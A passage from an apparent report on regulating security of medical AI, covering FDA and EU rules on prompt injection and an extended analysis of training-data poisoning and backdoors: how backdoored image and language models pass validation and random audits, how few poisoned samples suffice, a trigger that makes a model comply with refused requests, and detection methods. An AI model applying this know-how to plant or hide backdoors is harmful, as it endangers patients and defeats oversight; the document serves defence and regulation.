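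Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers focus on administrative tools and software that follows up on established guidelines while they wait for the FDA to explain what it will require of more ambitious products.

Tools that file letters, summarise charts and draft replies are among the least likely to go through premarket review, even though they are among the most exposed to prompt injection because they read text from outside the hospital all day.

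### What the FDA asks about manipulation

The FDA's fullest treatment of generative AI is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it published on 18 August 2026. The paper contains 26 questions, and the FDA took comments until 19 October. The agency explicitly leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

The paper sorts device functions by two measures: how independently the software acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In the examples Innolitics reports, advice on a cream for poison ivy carries low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care carries high risk. The FDA would expect more evidence for riskier functions. Neither measure covers how easily an outsider could get text into the software,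 although the agency already asks manufacturers, in its cybersecurity guidance, to rate how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

The proposed benchmark tests address security most clearly. The FDA lists ten elements, and one, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", covers adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift from the intended use. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail. Including prompt injection partly fills a gap in the FDA's 2025 draft, which omits it from its list of attacks.

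That element's heading may still be too narrow. Testing whether the software keeps to its purpose would catch a summariser that begins sending messages, but could miss one that leaves out an allergy, because writing a shorter summary is within its purpose. To catch the omission, testers would have to plant instructions in sample charts and then check the medical content of the summaries. Another element, for agents, covers recognising errors in tools and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions. This would help with a dangerous order but not with an omission.

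None of the ten elements Innolitics lists is a test for poisoned training data or a backdoor. The nearest thing is a proposed Foundation Model Device Master File, in which the developer of an underlying model could give the FDA confidential details about it, including where its training data came from. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA asks what would make the scheme useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

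The paper also asks how a manufacturer should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. Such a change could weaken a security defence that the manufacturer has already tested. However, the FDA proposes to test the finished product as the hospital will use it, so a good safety score for the underlying model would not be enough.

### Responses to the discussion paper

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by the regulatory professionals' association RAPS, and the advice conflicted. The biggest practical question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which prepares FDA applications for device makers, strongly favours this. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a model at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures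 that nobody predicted.

That argument is reasonable for ordinary failures but weaker for attacks. The monitoring the FDA has in mind includes repeating the benchmarks, watching for declining performance and having clinicians review a sample of real outputs. An attacker who tampers with three patients' charts in a year would barely affect the average, and a sample could easily miss all three.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the exchange will happen. The FDA has said that data gathered after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to act on this. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, while the premarket testing proposals appear to fit existing procedures.

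Other responses address which software the paper should cover. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part measure of risk but asks the FDA not to apply it to software outside the legal definition of a device. By contrast, Luis Gil Abinader, of the patient group Generation Patient, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight whether or not they are marketed for health.

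### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and that none was a generative AI device. UpDoc's description of its diabetes software, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, seems to contradict this. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company describes the product as the first medical device software to use language models that talk to patients.

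The two statements may be compatible, because UpDoc's language model does not decide the treatment. A doctor sets the insulin plan, the patient reports blood glucose by voice or text, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* notes that the FDA put the app in the same product category as drug dose calculators. Perhaps HHS counts a device as generative only when its model produces the medical content.

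UpDoc's design separates the language model from the part of the system that acts, so someone who manipulated the conversation could not rewrite the dosing formula. A false blood glucose reading could still lead to a wrong dose, but only within the limits the doctor had set.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model. It describes a "Conversation Service" and has one line on cybersecurity, which it calls appropriate for the device's connectivity and data handling. The company must have submitted much more than the FDA published, so the summary is poor evidence of how thoroughly reviewers examined the software. Still, a hospital cannot learn from the public summary whether anyone tested the app against prompt injection.

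More ambitious products are in development. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two that draft reports on chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2026, and Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

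Some patients can use generative tools before any such review. The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies gather data from real use without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

### General chatbots and health chatbots

When a hospital signs a contract for a general chatbot that will process patient records, the chatbot's maker becomes a business associate and must follow HIPAA's Security Rule. A doctor who pastes notes into a personal account bypasses that contract and may put the hospital in breach of HIPAA. Neither case involves a check on how well the model resists manipulation. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, but this requirement concerns very large-scale risks, and a model that passes could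 still mishandle a referral letter.

Patients who use a chatbot at home have less protection. If a hospital provides the chatbot, as with Epic's Ask Emmie, HIPAA covers the records it reads. HIPAA generally does not cover what a patient types into a commercial chatbot, because the company is neither a covered entity nor a contractor of one. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots either. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that patients' use of these chatbots was one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

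The FDA can treat a chatbot as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat people. A separate FDA policy on general wellness products covers low-risk software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, and the boundary between the two categories is not always obvious. In 2024, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users personal wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not need a premarket submission.

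States have begun to act on their own. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes rules that range from restrictions on therapy chatbots to a Utah programme that lets AI support prescribing under defined human oversight. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint, the first action of its kind. In January families who alleged that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises settled five lawsuits. The families complained of missing age checks and the lack of any procedure for getting help to a user in danger, but fixing these problems would not necessarily stop a chatbot from following instructions hidden in a web page.

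### The EU's new dates

The Medical Device Regulation already requires European manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify protections against unauthorised access. An independent body checks all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. For example, a2z Radiology AI announced in November 2026 that its software for detecting 182 findings on CT scans and helping to draft reports had passed such a check. The product is not FDA-cleared or on sale in the United States.

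The AI Act's duties to protect models against attacks will apply in addition to these. An AI device counts as high-risk under the Act if it needs that independent check. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the EU has postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

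Stand-alone high-risk systems, including software for triaging emergency patients, must now comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament says these dates are meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place first. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so a classifier in a medical device sold in early 2028 might be exempt for years.

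The duties themselves could also change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) confirms that AI devices keep their high-risk status under the Omnibus, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for them, with a smaller role for the AI Act. Manufacturers would follow one set of rules instead of two overlapping ones. Their duty to address each attack listed in the AI Act would then depend on how much of that list the device rules adopted.

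### Whether the law can catch up

People who trust compliance can see these gaps as temporary. Section 524B, for instance, applied to new submissions just three months after Congress passed it. According to Mondaq, the director of the FDA's digital health centre has said the agency's goal is "formal policy guidance" on generative AI. Regulators can also act before guidance exists. Covington notes that the FDA approved the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, years before Congress gave it explicit authority.

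Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which the federal office for health information technology oversees, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The Senate passed his separate bill on healthcare cybersecurity in October 2026. Any bill that does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

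The opposing view is that rules will always lag behind the tools. Mondaq describes the technology as "advancing faster than the regulatory framework". Duke's doctors, for example, are already using Scout. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance on them is still a draft. Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could take from several months to years. The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for medical devices will apply four years later if the date does not move again.

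Broad rules tend to cover new clinical AI tools immediately, while detailed rules come later. HIPAA applied to AI scribes from the day hospitals began using them, because it covers patient data in any software. But because it was written without any particular technology in mind, it offers little protection against a manipulated summary. A rule specific enough to require tests for prompt injection has to wait until regulators understand the attack and agree on a test.

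Congress deliberately exempted administrative software and reviewable decision support, so those tools will remain outside premarket review however quickly the FDA finishes its guidance. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their products exempt. A legislature could put the riskier tools under review, for instance by requiring a basic security test for any tool that reads outside documents and can change a patient's record, but some useful software would then reach hospitals later and cost more.

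## Whether required testing would reveal a poisoned model

A security test protects patients only if a compromised product would fail it. People who rely on compliance expect validation and audits to expose a poisoned model before it reaches a hospital. Supporters of model-level defences reply that a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one and still fail on the patients an attacker has chosen.

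### Why a backdoored model can pass

Validation can reveal a backdoor only if the test images contain its trigger, and an attacker will normally pick a trigger that ordinary scans don't contain. If one test image in 10,000 contained the trigger and the model misread every such image, measured accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this with handwritten digits and traffic signs. They copied some of the training images, gave each copy a small mark and a false label, and added the copies to the training data. The resulting models' error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean model's, but they gave the attacker's chosen answer on marked digits more than 99% of the time.

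Gu and colleagues also took a backdoored model that read American traffic signs and retrained it to read Swedish ones, as a hospital might adapt a downloaded model. The retrained model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, while a model that had never been backdoored scored 72.7%, so a buyer comparing their accuracy would have chosen the backdoored one. Its score fell to 61.6% when the mark was present.

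The same thing happens with chest X-rays. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) poisoned 1%, or about 47, of the 4,708 training images in a public collection, each shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The models then gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.9% of marked test images. Their accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for models trained on clean data.

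Ordinary validation would therefore miss this kind of backdoor. Fuzz testing and penetration testing, the minimum in the FDA's 2025 draft, would reveal it only if a tester happened to try the trigger.

A trigger that many patients share is easier to detect. In the scenario where an insider makes a pneumonia classifier fail on one demographic group, test images from that group contain the trigger. If the model found 90% of pneumonia cases overall but only 60% in that group, a test with 100 pneumonia patients from the group would probably show the gap. The FDA's draft already recommends reporting results separately for groups defined by traits such as age and sex. A regulator who saw the gap could refuse the product without knowing whether an attack caused it.

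A shared trigger is probably also harder to plant. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, studied backdoors in agents that learn by trial and error. Their proof assumes that the trigger never occurs in ordinary training data, and they expect the attack to work in practice only if the trigger is rare there. An age or ethnic group is not rare in training data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a million X-rays and 10% of its images show pneumonia. The model would learn from 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia images in that group, which would outweigh 250 falsely labelled ones. The false labels might make the model slightly worse for the group but would be unlikely to make it miss most cases.

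### What a random audit would find

A regulator could also require someone to inspect the training data. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 250 poisoned images in a set of one million, which is 0.025%. An auditor who draws 1,000 images at random would expect to pick a quarter of a poisoned image on average. The chance of picking at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1,000 ≈ 0.22

The audit would miss all 250 poisoned images about 78% of the time. The auditor would need to inspect about 12,000 images to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them.

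A reviewer may sample a poisoned image without recognising it. Abtahi and colleagues put disagreement among radiologists at about 3% to 5% of cases, even on expert panels. In a sample of 1,000 X-rays, a second reader might therefore honestly dispute 30 to 50 labels, and a single malicious label would look like any other disputed label.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested poisoned examples that pair a trigger phrase with a correct label, so that the model learns to associate the phrase with that label. They point out that people checking the data by hand would miss such examples. An audit that looks only for wrong labels would also miss them.

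### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

These audit figures depend on whether 250 examples would be enough to poison a model. The best evidence that a small, fixed number can be enough comes from language models.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models write gibberish whenever they were given a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

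For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. More clean data did not weaken the poison's effect in this experiment, though developers had reason to hope it would. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. Clean text without the trigger does little to prevent this, although they found that long further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

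Gibberish is easy to measure, but a doctor would notice it immediately. A more dangerous model would write fluently and plausibly while making one specific error, such as recommending the wrong drug for one kind of patient. Souly and colleagues planted more specific behaviours in two further experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the fine-tuning data so that the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the proportion. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

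None of these behaviours was clinical. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether more complex behaviour needs more examples, or test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive companies' later safety training.

Other studies show that a small number of examples can shift a model's judgement. Wan and colleagues put 20 to 400 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of roughly 5,000. A trigger phrase then made their models classify hostile text as positive or harmless nearly every time, on thirteen tasks outside the training set. Accuracy on ordinary text did not change. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers gave a model a bias that extended beyond the topics in those answers. Such a bias resembles a biased prescribing habit more closely than gibberish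 does.

The number of poisoned examples needed can also be much higher. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack on a two-stage training method. People first compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns which answers they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Poisoning just 212 comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But an attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, to affect the finished language model reliably. Fewer were enough if training lasted longer or the attack concerned a single topic.

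### False medical claims in training text

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular dataset for training language models (PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). They replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 AI-written articles, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8% (Futurism, *Poison the AI Well*).

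*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that poisoning the models did not change their scores on standard language benchmarks. NYU Langone, the hospital system that announced the research, says the most popular open benchmarks for judging medical models did not detect the poisoning either.

These models had learned false claims about a subject and had no secret trigger, so a tester who asked enough questions about vaccines could in principle have found the problem. The benchmarks presumably missed it because they measure general ability and medical knowledge across many subjects. A targeted test would need many questions to detect a rise as small as 4.8%, and the tester would have to guess which subject an attacker had chosen.

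*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a more direct attack, in which researchers fine-tuned open and commercial models on poisoned examples, which changed their answers on disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment. The poisoned data did not markedly degrade the models' performance. The study is good evidence that poisoning can produce targeted clinical errors, at least when the attacker can reach the fine-tuning data. It doesn't show that 250 web pages could do the same to a large model during its original training.

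Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers, so it does not depend on finding the poison. It compares the medical claims in each answer with biomedical knowledge graphs and flags those that don't fit. These graphs are databases of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the filter caught 91.9% of harmful answers and had an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flagged answers that were harmful, so the two figures imply that about one flagged answer in five was a false alarm.

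The filter works the same way whether a false claim comes from poisoning or an ordinary mistake. But it checks claims against general medical knowledge, not against the facts about a patient. It could flag a false claim that a vaccine causes a disease, but it could not detect that a summary had left out a patient's allergy, and it would not help with scans.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe. It advises developers and health systems to test models with deliberate misinformation and to compare their answers with biomedical databases.

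### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and constructed eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare systems, ranging from X-ray classifiers to software that helps allocate organs for transplant. They rate their confidence as medium in five scenarios and low in three. Their central claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system whatever the size of its training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%.

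Abtahi and colleagues also estimate that an attack would usually go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, but they suggest 3 to 5 years for transplant allocation, where patient numbers are small and outcomes take years to appear. They make clear that these are expert judgements. Nobody has measured detection times in real incidents, so the estimates are a reason to plan for slow detection but not evidence of how slow it would be.

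The claim about sample numbers has more apparent support, in the form of a table of success rates for six kinds of AI, but the studies cited in the table often tested something else.

| System in the review's table | Samples and success rate in the table | What the cited study did |
|---|---|---|
| Language model for clinical notes and diagnosis | 250–500 samples, 60–80% | Wan and colleagues used 20–400 examples on tasks such as judging sentiment, with nearly 100% success. |
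| Language model for clinical decisions, trained on human feedback | 100–250 samples, 60–75% | Rando and Tramèr corrupted the reward model with 212 examples but needed about 2,100 for the finished model. |
| Image classifier for radiology and pathology | 100–500 samples, 70–95% | Gu and colleagues used digits and traffic signs, and report success on digits with 10% of the training set, or about 6,000 images. |
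| Vision transformer (a newer type of image model) for medical images | 200–400 samples, 65–85% | The cited paper dates from 2018, before researchers introduced vision transformers. |
| Language model fine-tuned by several hospitals together | 250 samples, at least 60% | Wan and colleagues describe ordinary training in one place. |
| Agent for scheduling and workflow | 150–300 samples, 65–80% | Rathbun and colleagues tested video games, robot navigation, driving and stock trading. |

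Some of these mismatches may be citation errors. The model sizes and sample numbers in the table's first row closely resemble those in a study by Souly and colleagues that the review cites elsewhere. For image classifiers, the review cites a 2019 journal version of the work by Gu and colleagues, not the 2017 version. The table also refers readers to a supplement for more studies, which may support some of the figures.

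Another problem with the row on scheduling agents is that Rathbun and colleagues assume the attacker has broken into the computer that trains the agent. Abtahi and colleagues exclude that kind of access from their own threat model, which covers insiders who can only contribute data.

The general idea that a small number of poisoned samples can be dangerous still seems right. Tamang's 47 poisoned X-rays are better evidence for it in medical imaging than anything the table cites. But those 47 made up 1% of a small training set, 40 times the proportion in the example of 250 images in a million. Souly and colleagues showed that the proportion hardly matters for certain behaviours in language models, but assuming the same for X-ray classifiers is an extrapolation.

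The exact number of poisoned images makes little difference to ordinary validation, because the test images lack a rare trigger however many examples the attacker used to plant it. But the number greatly affects whether an audit of the training images would find any. If the attacker needed 2,500 images in a million, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one.

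### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record lists where each training image came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. Combined with cryptographic hashes, the record would expose anyone who altered an image after the hospital sent it to the manufacturer, but not an insider who mislabelled it before then.

A hospital that downloads a model can use a valid signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer released, but the developer may have trained the model on poisoned data.

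Provenance records become more useful once there is reason to suspect poisoning. In the example by Abtahi and colleagues, one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 images, of which 250 are poisoned. Those 250 are 0.025% of the whole collection but 1.25% of that hospital's images. If an auditor found one suspicious image and traced it to that hospital, a second sample of 1,000 images from the same source should contain about 12 more poisoned images. The manufacturer could then remove everything from that source and retrain the model. Without provenance records, it might have to discard the entire dataset.

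Hospitals that build their own models need these records too. Abtahi and colleagues argue that in-house development does not in itself protect a model, because an insider can reach the training data just as easily and the hospital probably has less security expertise than a large vendor.

### Searching the training data for a backdoor

Manufacturers can also use the trained model to look for suspicious examples. Before a classifier chooses a label, it turns each image into a list of internal numbers called activations. The final step of the model may treat poisoned images labelled "normal" the same way as images of normal lungs, but the poisoned images get that label because of the trigger, so their activations often differ. Two established methods use this difference.

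A *spectral signature* is a pattern that poisoned images leave in the activations. The software takes all the training images with one label and finds the direction in which their activations vary most. It then gives each image a score:

s = ((a − ā) · v)²

Here a is the vector of the image's activations, ā is the average vector for that label, and v is the direction in which these vectors vary most. If the trigger causes much of the variation, the poisoned images will get the highest scores.

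*Activation clustering* splits the images with each label into two groups, putting images with similar activations together. The smaller group is suspicious if it is clearly a minority, because it may consist of images that share a trigger. Tamang's version first reduces each image's activations to ten numbers, then flags the smaller group only if it contains no more than 35% of the images with that label. Without this limit, it would flag some images with every label, even when none were poisoned, because the method always produces two groups.

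Tamang tested both methods on the small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of everyday images with 50,000 for training. The first figure in each pair below is the spectral method's score for ranking poisoned images above clean ones, where 0.5 is the same as guessing. The second is the share of poisoned images that clustering flagged.

| Share of images poisoned | Chest X-rays | Everyday images |
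|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.986 and 99.6% | 0.934 and 91.6% |
| 5% | 0.940 and 99.8% | 0.811 and 96.0% |
| 10% | 0.894 and 99.5% | 0.545 and 0% |

These results are excellent for chest X-rays. Clustering also flagged none of the 4,708 images when the data were clean. A manufacturer that ran clustering on this dataset would have found nearly all the poison that ordinary accuracy testing missed.

On everyday images, both methods failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of marked test images. Clustering may have failed because of the 35% limit. The attacker had moved so many poisoned images into one class that they made up half of it and were no longer a clear minority. Tamang has not confirmed this and has no explanation for the spectral method's failure. Clustering also raised false alarms in two of five training runs on clean everyday images,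 flagging 1,731 images in one and 1,499 in the other.

Tamang also combined the two methods into a single score, which did better than the spectral method alone on the X-rays. Whether it beats clustering alone is unclear. In the one run Tamang reports in detail, a stricter rule that flagged an image only when both methods agreed found 61.7% of the poisoned images, while clustering alone found all of them.

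Abtahi and colleagues worry most about a small number of poisoned images in a large dataset, but the lowest share Tamang tested was 1%. If half of a million X-rays are labelled "normal", 250 poisoned images would make up 0.05% of that class. The largest source of variation among the other images would probably be differences in scanners or in how patients were positioned, and both methods might pick up that variation instead of the trigger. The spectral scores improved as the share of poison fell from 10% to 1%, but the trend is unlikely to continue down to 0.05%, because so few images have little influence on the average pattern.

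The attacker in these tests also used an obvious trigger, a bright square in one corner, and did not try to evade the detectors. Tamang notes that other researchers have designed triggers for medical images to survive existing defences. An adaptive attacker would presumably use one of those.

Similar tools exist for language models, with similar limits. Wan and colleagues removed the training examples that were hardest for a model to fit, which eliminated many poisoned examples but also some useful data. They describe the protection as moderate.

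### Comparing several models

Abtahi and colleagues propose a way to detect poisoning after a model is in use. Their framework, MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), runs several different models on the same case and shows doctors where the models disagree. The models might come from different vendors or be older versions of the same product. An attacker who has poisoned one of them has probably not poisoned the rest, so the compromised model's output should differ from the others' when the trigger appears.

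Models disagree for ordinary reasons too, so MEDLEY would first measure how often they do so in a particular hospital. It would then look for unusual changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. In the pneumonia scenario, radiologists would review cases from that group where the current and earlier versions gave different answers.

MEDLEY could work well against an attack that affects many patients. It is less suited to an attack on one person, because it is designed to look for patterns rather than investigate every disagreement. If models differ on 4% of cases, a hospital that takes 500 X-rays a day would see about 20 disagreements, and a single marked scan would add only one more.

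The models also have to be independent. If two vendors trained on the same public images or started from the same general model, both products could have the same backdoor and agree on the wrong answer. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which one poisoned general model reaches 50 to 200 institutions.

The researchers call their MEDLEY configurations unvalidated. They have not measured the computing power required, the number of false alarms or the extra work for doctors, and they list as an open question how to distinguish poisoning from a legitimate improvement in a new version. The principle is sensible, but no results yet show that the configurations would catch a real attack.

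The same review recommends designs that limit what a poisoned model can output. Its example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that converts a video of a smile into 13 points on the face and eight measurements. Simple code can reject a point in an anatomically impossible place. A poisoned model could still produce a measurement that was wrong but plausible. Many diagnoses, including pneumonia on an X-ray, are also hard to reduce to a few measurements with known limits.

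### What a regulator could require now

Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require tests of resistance to poisoning in premarket submissions. Article 15 of the EU AI Act already names data poisoning but does not prescribe a test. Some of the available methods are much closer to ready than others.

Provenance records and hashes are ready for use because they rely on established technology, an inspector can check them without understanding the model, and the FDA's draft already suggests hashes. A regulator could require a manufacturer to trace any training image to its source within a few days, and could check compliance by choosing images at random. The requirement would deter some insiders and make it much easier to clean up after an attack, but it would not show that the data are free of poisoning.

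It is also practical to validate the model on images from hospitals that contributed no training data and to report results for each patient group. This would reveal a model that fails a whole group, whether because of poisoning or a shortage of data, but it would not reveal a rare trigger.

Regulators could already require manufacturers to measure how well they detect backdoors, but it is too early to set a pass mark. Asking manufacturers only to run a detector would prove little, because a clean report could mean that the data were clean or that the detector had failed, as it did on Tamang's everyday images. A regulator could instead ask the manufacturer to train a copy of its classifier on data with a deliberately planted backdoor, then report how many of the planted images its detector found and how many clean images it flagged. The test should include cases where well under 1% of the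 images are poisoned, and at least one trigger designed to evade detection. For an image classifier, this would take a few extra training runs.

Repeating the original training of a large language model for such a test would be far too expensive. A regulator could instead ask for evidence of how often the model repeats known medical falsehoods across many subjects and how many of them an output filter catches, similar to what Alber and colleagues produced. The FDA could add such tests to the benchmarks in its 2026 discussion paper.

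Requiring every hospital to run several models side by side would be premature. A regulator could fund a trial of MEDLEY or something similar. In the meantime, it could ask manufacturers to compare each retrained version of a model with the previous one on a fixed set of images, and to explain any change in the answers for a group of patients.

Required testing is hardest to apply to products built on another company's model. Both detectors Tamang tested need the training data as well as the model's activations, and a manufacturer that licenses a general model usually has neither the data nor a right to see it. A regulator could require the supplier to run the tests and share the results, or require the manufacturer to state in its application that nobody has searched the supplier's training data for a backdoor.

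## Whether privacy protection makes poisoning harder to detect

Privacy law limits how hospitals share training data, because the data describe patients. Some researchers argue that these limits also make it easier for attackers to hide poisoning. If they are right, a hospital that complies with privacy law may become more vulnerable to poisoning.

### The claim that privacy law shields attackers

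Abtahi and colleagues make this argument with a scenario in which a coordinated group poses as patients at clinics across a health system and gives false histories. AI scribes record what they say, and the health system later trains other models on the records. Nobody breaks into a computer, the visits happen and the bills are accurate. Each record looks ordinary, so an investigator would have to compare many patients to notice the coordination. Abtahi and colleagues know of no precedent for such an attack and rate their confidence in the scenario as low.

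The article argues that HIPAA and the GDPR discourage the comparison. It says most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules, but gives no figures. Discrimination law also makes hospitals wary of labelling patients as suspicious. A hospital may also need evidence of an attack to justify the search that would produce that evidence.

The researchers concede that both laws permit some processing for healthcare operations and security, and they call the difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". They worded this more strongly in the abstract of their preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), which says the laws "paradoxically might shield attackers from detection". The published article's abstract says only that the laws may complicate detection.

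### What HIPAA and the GDPR allow

HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets a hospital use patient records for its own "health care operations" without asking the patients. *§ 164.501 Definitions*, in the US government's online eCFR, lists quality assessment, patient safety activities, and auditing, including fraud detection, among these operations. The definition doesn't mention AI, but a search for records that could make a diagnostic model fail fits naturally under patient safety or auditing. Abtahi and colleagues list ethics-board approval, de-identification and data-use agreements among the conditions for using records, but those conditions mostly concern research. A hospital would have to make sure its search didn't become research, because a study whose main purpose is to produce general knowledge does not count as operations.

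Comparing records between hospitals is harder. Section 164.506(c), reproduced in the law firm Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, lets one hospital send another a patient's record for quality, safety or fraud detection only if both have had a relationship with that patient. Such sharing would help catch a false patient who visited several hospitals, but not a group of false patients who each visited a different one.

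HIPAA also allows a contractor that works for several hospitals to combine their records to analyse the operations of each, a practice known as data aggregation. A company that supplies AI scribes to 50 hospitals could therefore search all their records for the same story, if its contracts allow this.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, plus a specific exception for health data. Abtahi and colleagues point to Article 6(1)(f), on legitimate interests, and Article 9(2)(i), on public interests in health such as the safety of care and of medical devices. But public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, which affects many European hospitals. The health exception also needs a basis in EU or national law, so whether a use is lawful may differ from one country to the next.

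Abtahi and colleagues also say that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or similarly significant effects. But Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and software that flags 50 similar histories for a person to examine does not usually make such a decision. Leaving the suspicious records out of a training set does not change those patients' care either. However, a filter that repeatedly removed genuine records from one ethnic group could make the model worse for that group.

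In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, do not present privacy and data integrity as conflicting goals. They call for measures to protect the quality and integrity of training data, and they think keeping data in each organisation makes auditing easier because the organisation can see more clearly how it uses them.

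The legal texts allow much more detection than the preprint's abstract suggests. A hospital still has to write a monitoring protocol, record its legal basis and limit who sees the results, so a cautious lawyer may find it easier to say no. Regulators could remove much of the doubt by publishing guidance that confirms when hospitals may search records for poisoning.

### How federated learning hides a malicious hospital

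Privacy technology can obstruct detection more than the law does. In federated learning, the hospitals that train a pneumonia classifier together never pool their X-rays. The AEPD and EDPS describe the usual procedure:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own X-rays, which changes the model's weights.
3. Each hospital sends the server an update, which is a list of the changes to its weights.
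4. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and applies the result to the shared model.
5. The server sends out the new model, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model is accurate enough.

Both backdoor detectors that Tamang tested need the training images, which nobody outside the hospital can see. The server receives only each hospital's update, which may contain millions of numbers with no obvious meaning and has the same format whether or not the training images were poisoned.

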